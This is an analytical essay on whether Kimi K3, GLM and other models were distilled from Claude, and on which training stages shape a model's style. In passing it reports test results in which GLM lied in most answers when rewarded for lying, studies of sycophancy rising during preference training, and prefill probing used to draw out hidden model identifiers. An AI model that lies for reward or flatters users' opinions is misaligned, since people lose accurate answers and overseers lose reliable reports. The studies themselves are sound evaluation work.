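Greenblatt also wrote the beginning of K3's answer and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. K3 then produced identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which programmers use to request a particular version of Claude. Claude models don't give these identifiers when asked about themselves, so K3 is unlikely to have learned them from ordinary conversations with Claude. It could have learned them from logs that label each response with the model that wrote it. This is the strongest self-naming evidence because it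 suggests a particular kind of training data. But programmers also include such identifiers in public code, and Moonshot could have obtained labelled logs from a dataset that someone else had collected.

The main rival explanation for self-naming is AI-written text on the web. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, almost any model trained to act as an assistant was liable to claim that OpenAI had made it, since the web offered few other examples of AI assistants. According to a reader's comment on *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey from March 2026, some models pretrained on text from before 2022, and fine-tuned without being given a name, call themselves Siri or Alexa. They presumably picked up these names from their pretraining text, not through distillation.

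The survey put 56 queries to each of 102 models, with no instructions about who they were. More than a third gave another model's name at least once. The highest rates were 77% for a version of DeepSeek V3.2 and 39% for Kimi K2.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also called itself ChatGPT and DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. A later survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, tested 190 models in eight languages. About 60% gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers.

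American companies have faced the same accusation. Within hours of its launch in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 identified itself as Qwen to some users who asked in Chinese what model it was, and a commentator claimed that Anthropic had distilled Alibaba's model. The software company Kilo thinks the more likely cause is a mixture of contaminated training data, sensitivity to the prompt and perhaps rerouted requests. Anyone who treats K3's answer as proof of distillation would have to treat Claude's as proof too.

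A wrong name that a model gives consistently is better evidence than an occasional slip. In the larger survey, when Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. A model called Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88% of its answers, but they were scattered over more than a dozen identities, so they don't need a specific explanation the way Kimi's pattern does.

How much such a pattern should change someone's mind depends on how common it is without distillation:

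odds after = odds before × P(wrong name | distilled) / P(wrong name | not distilled).

Suppose that 60% of models trained heavily on Claude's answers sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 20% of other recent models do too. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If a model called itself Claude, the odds that it was trained heavily on Claude's answers would then triple, so someone who started at 50% would move to 75%. As more of Claude's text appears on the web, the 20% will rise and the name will become weaker evidence.

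A correct name is even weaker evidence that a model didn't learn from another developer's model, because developers can train a model to give it. *Data Explorer*, by ZenMux, a company that sells access to many developers' models, reports tests of 48 models in ten languages. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the right name every time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI in 77.1% of its answers, compared with 2.2% for the earlier V4 Flash. GLM 5.1 named Google in a quarter of its answers, while two versions of GLM 5.3 almost always identified themselves correctly. Such large differences between neighbouring versions probably come more from how carefully developers trained the models to give their names than from changes of teacher model.

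### Telling GLM and Kimi that they are Claude

In another part of the July tests, the researchers checked whether seven models had learned Claude as a distinct character or only its name. They changed a single line of the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The line "You are Claude" should bring out Claude's behaviour in a model that had learned the character, but make no difference in one that had learned only the name.

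On six topics that are politically sensitive in China, GLM 5.2's share of uncensored answers rose from 17% to 85%. In five scenarios that offered a reward for lying, such as a job that depended on claiming to have finished a summary, GLM lied in 63% to 69% of its answers with no system prompt and in 22% when it answered as Claude.

Most of the change in GLM's behavior had little to do with Claude in particular. When the prompt placed GLM's developer in the West without mentioning Claude, 62% to 81% of GLM's political answers were uncensored. Giving GLM any assistant identity, including its own, lowered its rate of lying to between 20% and 40%, and a prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%.

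Kimi K3 hardly changed in these two tests, but they left little room for change. It lied in only 1% of its answers to begin with, and Moonshot's servers blocked 40 of the 48 political questions before they reached the model. Wording gives a fairer comparison. The table shows the percentage of answers to the lying scenarios that contained each marker. The first marker is an opening such as "I want to be direct with you".

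| Model | Honesty opening with "with you" | "Genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 92 |
| GLM | 12 | 28 | 11 | 54 |
| GLM as Claude | 42 | 69 | 61 | 93 |
| Kimi | 11 | 56 | 21 | 95 |
| Kimi as Claude | 11 | 48 | 23 | 92 |

When GLM answered as Claude, it used the honesty opening three and a half times as often as before. It also used "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers and em dashes in 93%, though the real Claude almost never used either in these scenarios. The researchers conclude that GLM had learned a stereotype of how Claude talks. It could have learned this from web pages about Claude as easily as from Claude's own answers.

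Kimi's wording stayed much the same under either name. It used the honesty opening an eighth as often as Claude, and em dashes about as often as GPT-5.2. Greenblatt's probes gave similarly mixed results. K3 sounded like Claude when it described its values, but more like OpenAI's models in its hidden reasoning. So although K3 gave its name as Claude, much of its style did not suggest Claude as the source.

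The researchers suggest that any Claude text in Kimi's training had blended into a single default character, so there was no separate Claude character to elicit. The results fit equally well with Kimi having learned little of Claude's manner in the first place. The researchers also chose the markers by hand for one unusual kind of conversation. One person thezvi quotes found K3 "very Claude like" in ordinary use.

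### How a student can learn a name from style

In another experiment from July 2026, student models learned to give their teacher's name from data that never mentioned it. This undermines a defence of Moonshot that some people made in online arguments about K3. They argued that replacing "Claude" with "Kimi" in training data is so easy that a company that had distilled Claude would surely have done it, and that the name "Claude" must therefore have come from the web.

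The researchers took about 1,000 everyday questions from a public dataset and collected answers from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They removed every example that mentioned a model, a lab or AI in general. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of each student model on one teacher's answers, and another on the answers people wrote for the same dataset. They asked each student 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

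The table shows how often the 32B base version of Olmo 3 named its teacher's family, in percent.

| Teacher | Before fine-tuning | After human answers | After the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 45.5 | 70.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 52.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 54.0 |

Fine-tuning on human answers, used as a control, raised the share of answers naming GPT by 20 points, partly because the fine-tuned student named some model more often. GPT-4o's answers added another 25 points. The human answers did not change the share naming Claude, so the rise of about 50 points with Claude's answers came from Claude's text. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on this student.

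This probably happens because the student already associated the style with the name. Its pretraining data included plenty of text in Claude's style with Claude's name nearby, and fine-tuning on that style made the name more likely. Across nine base models, the effect was stronger in those with more recent pretraining data, and Pythia, which predates most AI-written web text, showed no effect. The students also tended to name older and more famous models than their teachers. A Qwen model trained on Sonnet 4's answers identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a name it can't have learned from the filtered answers.

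To check that style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English, without any formatting. This removed nearly the whole effect in two of the three student models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the effect's 66 points remained, so the content of the answers must sometimes matter too.

A model trained on Claude's text can call itself Claude without adopting Claude's opinions. A large Qwen model called itself Claude in 40.3% of answers after training on text from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. When asked about Taiwan, the Sonnet-trained model still called the island an inalienable part of China in all five attempts, whereas Sonnet 4 called its status contested.

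These results make self-naming harder for either side of a dispute to use as evidence. A student can learn its teacher's name even after the name is removed from the data, so K3's answers are compatible with a company having distilled Claude and carefully removed its name. But a thousand everyday answers can be enough to produce the name, and they would teach a student very little else. Text in Claude's style from another source, such as a model that had learned from Claude, would presumably have the same effect. The researchers ran each setup only once, and ten students that had already been through a developer's own fine-tuning gave very uneven results. The researchers are unsure whether the effect could help detect distillation.

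### What the account records show

Anthropic's accusations did not depend on how any model writes. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

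The evidence Anthropic described came from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and reports from other companies. DeepSeek's alleged accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. In Moonshot's case, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The activity attributed to MiniMax matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of that traffic moved to it within a day.

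Records like these can show who collected Claude's answers, which no style test can do. They are much weaker evidence of what happened to the answers afterwards, or of how much the resulting models gained from them. Anthropic is a competitor, and it used the same announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. It described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

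The records also suggest why comparing style might miss real distillation. Some of DeepSeek's alleged prompts used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. Training on such grades would not expose the student to Claude's prose. One commentator quoted by thezvi guessed that Claude accounted for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains, with 3 of the 15 points coming from copied outputs and the other 12 from using leading models as judges. If that guess is roughly right, most of Claude's contribution would have left little trace in K3's wording.

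In September 2026 Anthropic widened its accusations to seven Chinese developers. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), they included Zhipu, which makes GLM, and Alibaba, to which Anthropic attributed a single operation of 151 million exchanges. If that is accurate, Qwen is a poor control for self-naming, because Alibaba, which develops it, may have collected far more of Claude's text than Moonshot did. Greenblatt's Qwen model never called itself Claude, but that may not show how a model with no special connection to Claude behaves.

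Anthropic also alleged that some of these operations had passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. When a service does this, an answer that identifies the model as Claude is correct.

### The White House claim about Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, about a week after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, Kratsios cited US government information describing an internal Moonshot platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it covertly and on an industrial scale.

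*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several AI experts disputed the claim the next day. Some called it "political" or "reckless". They objected that the White House had given no proper justification, and that training on a model's output isn't theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in it. The second objection is legal and doesn't address whether Moonshot used Claude's text.

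Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave a more factual reply. He said that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 came out on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out a short round of fine-tuning near the end. It also doesn't apply to earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of distilling. The identifier in Greenblatt's probes belongs to one of these earlier models, Opus 4.5.

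China's Ministry of Commerce also flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

People have also drawn opposite conclusions from K3's abilities. Dean Ball, a former White House official now at OpenAI, wrote that distillation couldn't explain its performance. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggested that K3's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. But a developer that concentrated on popular benchmarks would get the same uneven results without any teacher. Moonshot has since published K3's weights, so outsiders can read its token probabilities, but DistillDetect would still need a checkpoint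 from before the alleged distillation.

The newer official claims cover more companies but leave the same gap. The September advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, describes routes such as proxy services and bulk subscriptions, and calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted in October that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

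In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs*, these describe firms and universities using OpenAI's and other American models to write training data for Qwen and other systems. The developers named the teacher models themselves, so nobody had to infer them from the student models' prose. The documents show that the practice is common, but other developers' papers and patents can't show what Moonshot or Z.AI used to train Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2.

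## Assigning a style to a training stage

In the disputes over Kimi and GLM, outsiders couldn't see what text the models had trained on. The developers of some open models have released the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. Even with these, it is hard to say which stage gave a model its style.

Assigning a style to a training stage is difficult partly because people conflate when the style appeared in this model with what process first produced it, which may have happened in a different model. Suppose a company's raters liked answers with bold headings, and preference training taught its model to use them. Another developer then fine-tunes a student on that model's answers. The student learns the headings during SFT, although they originated in the teacher's preference training and the student's developer may never have asked a rater about them. Someone who attributes the student's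 headings to human raters is right about their origin, but would be wrong to conclude that the student learned them in preference training.

### A stage's contribution

The question of when a style appeared has a simple measure. Let f(M_k) be how often a feature occurs in the model's responses after stage k. The contribution of that stage is

c_k = f(M_k) − f(M_(k−1)),

and the contributions of all the stages add up to the total change since the base model.

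Here are invented figures for the average number of bold headings per response in two versions of a model. Both versions have the same base model, preference pairs and reinforcement learning, and differ only in who wrote the SFT data.

| SFT data | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Human-written | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

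With teacher-written data, SFT contributes 3.0 of the total rise of 3.4, or 88%, while DPO adds 0.5 and RLVR subtracts 0.1. With human-written data, SFT contributes 0.3, or 9% of the total, while DPO adds 2.6 and RLVR adds 0.4. DPO becomes the main cause, although the preference pairs are identical in both cases. The judge used to create those pairs tends to choose answers with about three headings. With teacher-written data, the model already writes that many when DPO begins, so DPO adds little.

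A large contribution from one stage doesn't mean that the style depends on that stage, either. The two versions end up with almost the same number of headings, so a developer who replaced the teacher's text because of the first row would eliminate few of them.

Suppose the teacher's own headings rose from 0.3 to 3.2 per response during its preference training. Then both rows reflect someone's preference for headings, which reached the first student through the teacher's text and the second through the preference pairs.

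The base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so researchers often show it a few worked examples first, and the formatting of those examples can affect its responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) checks for this by giving three examples to the base versions of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B (a model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama), once with lists and bold type and once with the same content in plain text. If the base model in the invented example wrote two headings per response after seeing formatted examples, SFT's contribution would fall from 3.0 to 1.1, although the training hadn't changed.

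### Same stages, different data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made a comparison of this kind with versions of Olmo 3 7B. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and they measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of those answers, which mostly reflects differences in meaning. The Think version, which reasons at length before answering, learned from two teachers at SFT. The Instruct version, which answers directly, learned from a broader mixture of sources. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

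The table shows how much diversity each stage added or removed, in percent of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct end up with nearly the same diversity, but they lose different amounts of it at each training stage. DPO would seem to have little effect on diversity if only Think were studied, and an important one if only Instruct were. Karouzos and colleagues think DPO had little effect on Think because SFT had left little diversity to remove. DPO adds few headings in the first row of the invented example for the same reason.

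The comparison is less clean than the table suggests. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That checkpoint had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's SFT raised it to 62%. The table's −38 therefore combines a loss of 62 points during Think's SFT with a gain of 24 during Instruct's. The DPO data also differed, since Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT. Neither version trained on human-written answers alone, so the experiment compares mixtures of teacher text with each other.

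The team also tested whether Think's answers were alike because it wrote out its reasoning. They suppressed the reasoning by starting each response with an empty thinking section. Accuracy fell, by 32 points on the hardest mathematics set, but diversity didn't recover, so training had changed the answers themselves, not just the format used to reach them.

Loss of diversity and change in style are separate effects, so the training stage that narrows what a model writes about need not be the one that changes its style. On creative writing prompts, Think's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

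Which training stage has the larger effect can also depend on the size of the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways a model might continue a text, while Olmo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7B model, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

### The teacher's signature after distillation

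Jang and colleagues used SCOUT, their method for tracing a student to its teacher through grammatical patterns, to follow teachers' styles from stage to stage in 13 public training sequences. They knew at least one teacher for each sequence.

| Teacher they tracked | Students | Training after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | DPO, then RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Skywork-OR1 32B, AceReason 14B | Reinforcement learning |
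| GPT-4o | Olmo 2 7B, 13B and 32B, OLMoE | DPO, then RLVR |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Sky-T1 7B | Reinforcement learning, more SFT, reinforcement learning |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Sky-T1 32B | Preference optimisation |
| GLM-4.6 | DeepDive 4B and 30B | Reinforcement learning |
| Mixtral | Merlinite 7B | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback |

For each checkpoint, they calculated a margin, how much closer the student's writing was to the teacher's than to that of the 12 other candidates, on average. They subtracted the margin of the checkpoint before distillation. The result was positive straight after distillation in all 13 sequences and stayed positive at all 21 later checkpoints. Both findings held on each of two sets of mathematics prompts. So the teacher's style appeared at distillation, and neither preference optimisation nor reinforcement learning removed it.

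Requiring only a positive change is a weak test, though. Suppose a student's margin is 0.2 before distillation, 1.5 after it and 0.6 after reinforcement learning. The change since the start is still positive at 0.4, but the student has lost about 70% of what it gained from distillation.

Comparing models with their distilled parents gives a better idea of how much of the teacher's style survives. Jang and colleagues did this for 12 public models descended from two of R1's students, comparing each model's margin with its parent's. R1's signature had become stronger in seven of the 12 on one set of mathematics prompts, but in only three on the other. Two of the 12 had trained on R1's text again, one through further SFT and one through DPO with R1's answers as the preferred responses. The results support the idea that a teacher's style persists through later training, but they don't show that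 later training generally strengthens it.

In the Olmo 3 sequences, Qwen3 32B wrote preferred responses for the DPO stage but was not among the 13 candidates. If it writes more like R1 than the other candidates do, its text could have helped keep the margin high after SFT. The base model had already trained on reasoning traces, so the measured jump at SFT may be too small.

Later training can change a signature if it introduces new text. As the section on tracing methods described, a few hundred responses from a second teacher were enough to change SCOUT's result. This fits the idea that SFT replaces one writing style with another, while later rewards mostly adjust the existing style.

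*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found much the same when it tracked individual habits that Tülu 3 models had learned from particular parts of their SFT data. Some habits grew during DPO and RLVR and others shrank, but they generally did not disappear. The paper found no simple rule for predicting whether a habit would grow or shrink.

### Correctness rewards and preferred answers

A reward for correct answers has no direct interest in tone. Suppose a model opens with "Certainly" with probability p, and its average reward is a when it does and b when it doesn't. The average reward overall is then pa + (1 − p)b. Reinforcement learning changes the log-odds of the opening, log(p / (1 − p)), in the direction that raises this average, and the strength of the push is

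p(1 − p)(a − b).

If the model solves 60% of problems with either opening, a − b is zero and so is the push. The probability of "Certainly" may still drift, but only by chance. Now suppose a judge favors the opening, giving an average reward of 0.7 with it and 0.3 without it. For a model that uses it half the time, the push is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

The factor p(1 − p) also suggests why reinforcement learning would amplify formats that a model already uses. The factor is 0.25 for a format that appears in half the responses and about 0.001 for one that appears in a thousandth of them. With the same advantage in reward, the common format gets a push about 250 times as strong. Reinforcement learning can only reward formats that the model produces, and SFT largely determines which formats those are.

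DPO doesn't have this limit, because the responses in its pairs can come from other models. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and this can also make any feature that is more common in the preferred responses more likely. If 60% of preferred responses have headings and 20% of rejected ones do, DPO is likely to teach the model to use headings, even if the judge chose on accuracy alone.

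*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a related habit, agreeing with the user too readily. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate of such agreement more than doubled at DPO and stayed high through RLVR. The DPO data included 125,000 of the Qwen3 pairs described earlier and 125,000 pairs judged by GPT. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less of this agreement than training on the Qwen pairs alone. Both runs used the same algorithm, so DPO alone doesn't fully explain the habit, which also depends on who wrote the pairs and who chose between them.

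*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) also found that post-training made models agree more with a user's stated opinion in all four open pipelines it examined. The sharpest rise came during DPO in Olmo 3.1 32B, where the measured effect of the opinion rose from 19 to 42. Agreement is partly about content, so neither result measures tone alone.

There is decent evidence that correctness rewards disturb a model's writing less than SFT does. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their base model's diversity on creative writing, which their training had not rewarded. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same dataset, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning. Both improved from 40.0% to about 70% at mathematics, but on a test of common sense the SFT copy fell from 77.6% to 30.1%, while the reinforcement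 learning copy slipped only to 76.1%. A comparison of the models' internal activations showed that SFT had quickly added many specialised features, whereas reinforcement learning had mostly preserved the base model's.

They did not measure tone. Only the SFT copy imitated whole written solutions, so the difference between the copies may come from that text as much as from the algorithm.

There is less evidence for amplification. For Instruct, Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on its own removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems, apparently by concentrating the model on the dominant correct method. The same stage made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined how many directions a Tülu 3.1 model uses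 in its internal representations. SFT and DPO increased the number, but RLVR reduced it and made the model's solutions less varied. These results show that a model can come to use fewer of its existing options, but they don't show that a correctness reward makes a particular inherited format, such as a teacher's headings, more common.

In practice, reinforcement learning stages also reward more than their names indicate. If longer solutions are right more often, a reward for correct answers also rewards length. Olmo 3's "RLVR" stage included format checks and a model judge, either of which could change the tone.

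### Fiction written at each stage

Four studies from 2026 look at where AI-like writing comes from, and they point to different training stages. In the most detailed, *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human stories at four points and had four checkpoints of a 32B Olmo model write the rest. The table shows results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
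|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps between sentences | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Distance from the human range of styles | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variety of style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Human writers linger on a subject and then jump, while the models move in steadier steps that become steadier still with training. The team's figures show almost no further change at RLVR, although the team writes that each successive stage narrows the stories. This small change is expected if a correctness reward doesn't affect style.

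How much of the style change came from SFT depends on the measure. SFT accounts for about half of the total change in topic jumps, 59% of the change in distance from human style, and 94% of the fall in variety between stories. But across five continuations of the same opening, SFT reduced variety by only 17%, and most of the loss came at DPO.

The base model is also an unusual baseline. Its styles were six times as varied as those of the human stories, and 47% of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with about 20% in the human stories and 7.5% after RLVR. Some of the variety and conflict that SFT removed was therefore in excess of the human level. The base model also received only the opening of the story, while later checkpoints received an instruction in a chat format, so the comparison between the base model and the SFT checkpoint reflects a change in prompt as well as training.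 Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a separate check on the prompt format.

Teacher text could explain much of the result. Jang and colleagues list GPT-4o as a teacher of Olmo 2 32B and R1 as a teacher of Olmo 3 32B, so whichever model wrote the stories had learned from another model's writing during SFT. By the end of training, it wrote in nearly the same style whether the opening came from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop or a free publishing site. Imitating a teacher could have that effect, but so could training with a judge that rewards a narrow range of styles. The team says it can identify the stage where the style changed but can't separate the effects of the data from those of the rewards. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the names and settings that recur in AI-written stories to preference data, which is some evidence that the teacher's SFT text isn't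 the only source.

### Two verdicts on base models

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) concluded that post-training introduces or amplifies the AI-like style. Mahapatra, using a different set of models, concluded that base models already have the style. The researchers also prompted their models differently, which may explain why the results appear to conflict.

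Anand and colleagues had base models and their finished versions continue the same human-written openings of news articles, essays, stories and other texts. They kept only continuations of similar length and discarded incoherent ones from the base models. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the finished models' text as AI-written and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% of the finished models' text and 2.9% of the base models'.

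This is strong evidence that something in post-training changes the writing, but comparing only the base and finished models can't show which stage is responsible. Detectors presumably learn what AI text looks like from widely used assistants, so a base model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers might well get a similar score even without preference training. The same limit applies to the team's other finding, that the change partly corresponds to a single direction in a model's activations. Removing that direction lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 percentage points in eight of 11 models. But the team calculated the direction by subtracting the base model's average activations from the finished model's, so it combines the effects of every stage in between. Removing it also lowered the rate by less than six points in Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, which are unfortunately the models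 whose training data outsiders can inspect.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compares how often 24 features, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in a model's output and in a large sample of mostly human text. A score of 100% means that a feature is equally common in both. The table shows the average score across the 24 features.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value for the difference |
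|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 808% | 10,460% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 397% | 1,087% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,239% | 1,064% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 294% | 698% | 0.46 |

In three of the four pairs the average rose by a factor of between 2.4 and 13, but no difference is statistically significant. Mahapatra infers from this that alignment training neither creates nor worsens the overuse. The inference doesn't follow, because the test couldn't distinguish even these increases from chance when a few features dominate the averages. Headers alone account for over 80% of the tuned OLMo model's score, and "delve into" accounts for about 60% of the Llama 3.1 8B base model's. The paper also describes the origin of the overuse inconsistently, as "upstream of alignment" in one place and "later in the pipeline" in another.

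Even so, something must explain why a base model writes "delve into" at 178 times the normal rate. Base models may have picked up an assistant's style from AI-written web pages. ChatGPT made the phrase notorious, and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, when the web already held a great deal of ChatGPT's text. Pythia, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT, had the lowest score in the study, 113%, which is consistent with this explanation. But Pythia is also by far the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, and the Mistral base model scored only 294%, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

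Mahapatra prefers another explanation, that people ask models for formal expository text, in which headers and lists are common anyway. If so, comparing model output with all kinds of web text would exaggerate the overuse. This would explain the use of headers better than the use of "delve into".

The difference in prompts could explain why the two studies disagree. A base model continuing the opening of a human essay can follow that essay's style, while one given only a topic has no style to follow and may write like an AI assistant if it has learned that style. Post-training would then make the style the default rather than create it. Running both kinds of prompt on the same base models would be an easy way to test this.

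### Em dashes and the case for RLHF

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) determines how often models use em dashes. In this account, pretraining on documents full of markdown makes models tend to use dashes as dividers, and RLHF then strengthens or weakens the tendency. As evidence, Freeburg compares essays that 12 models from five companies wrote on the same everyday topics, with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for five of the models.

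| Model | No restriction | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 stays within what some people do.

Besides RLHF, the companies differ in their pretraining data, SFT data and teachers, and any of these could change how often a model uses dashes. Freeburg concedes that "RLHF" is shorthand in the paper for all of these decisions, so the claim that post-training matters still holds, but without the specific claim about human feedback. The distinction matters for DeepSeek V3, which kept most of its dashes under the instruction, as GPT-4.1 did and Claude did not. Shared preferences among raters could explain the similarity to GPT-4.1, but so could SFT on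 OpenAI's text, which US agencies have accused DeepSeek of using.

The only comparison within a model family is between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version used none in 9,241. If the two versions used dashes equally often, all four would appear in the base version's text about 5% of the time, so the drop is uncertain. If it is real, Llama's SFT examples may have contained few dashes. GPT-5.4's low rate shows that a company can largely remove the habit from one generation to the next, but not at which stage OpenAI did so.

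In Mahapatra's study, the 13 models used em dashes on average only 18.4% as often as the comparison text, and only GPT-4o mini is known to have exceeded that text's rate. Whether AI overuses em dashes therefore depends on which models and which human writers someone compares.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

A developer could test which training stage produced a style by starting from one base model and changing the author of the SFT data, the source of the preference pairs and the judge, one at a time, while measuring the same features after every stage.

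Varying the teacher is the best-tested part. In the earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, two copies of a Qwen base model went through a single round of SFT, one learning from Llama and the other from Gemma. Jang and colleagues tested several base models with three teachers. For 17 of their students, the teachers could be reshuffled in 15,552 ways within groups that shared a base model and training prompts. The true assignment gave the largest average movement towards the assigned teacher. These results leave little doubt that the teacher's text causes the change seen right after distillation.

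Human-written controls are rarer. The July 2026 study of models that give the wrong name used them, and they mattered because human answers alone also made one student more likely to call itself GPT. For style, the useful version of this control would train one student on a teacher's text and another on human text, then give both identical preference training. If both end up with the same headings and cadences, the teacher's text was sufficient to produce the style but not necessary.

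To separate the effect of the judge's taste from the effect of the writing in the pairs, a developer could collect one set of responses and have humans, GPT and Qwen each choose between them. The Olmo 3 comparison between Qwen pairs and GPT-judged pairs changed both the writers and the method of choosing, so its results don't separate their effects.

The order of stages can also vary. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) argues that a single sequence can't separate a stage's effect from effects inherited from earlier stages. It therefore compares models trained along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm), and SFT followed by both in either order. The experiments tested which values models favour when choosing between numbered options, so someone would have to repeat the design with ordinary prose to learn about style.

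Here is how it might look for headings, again with invented numbers and human-written SFT data:

| Path | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0.4 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO | 3.0 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO | 3.0 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 3.4 |

DPO adds about 2.5 headings wherever it comes in the training order. Reinforcement learning adds 0.1 when headings are rare and 0.4 when DPO has already made them common. This difference would be direct evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies a format already present. Existing studies lack such evidence.

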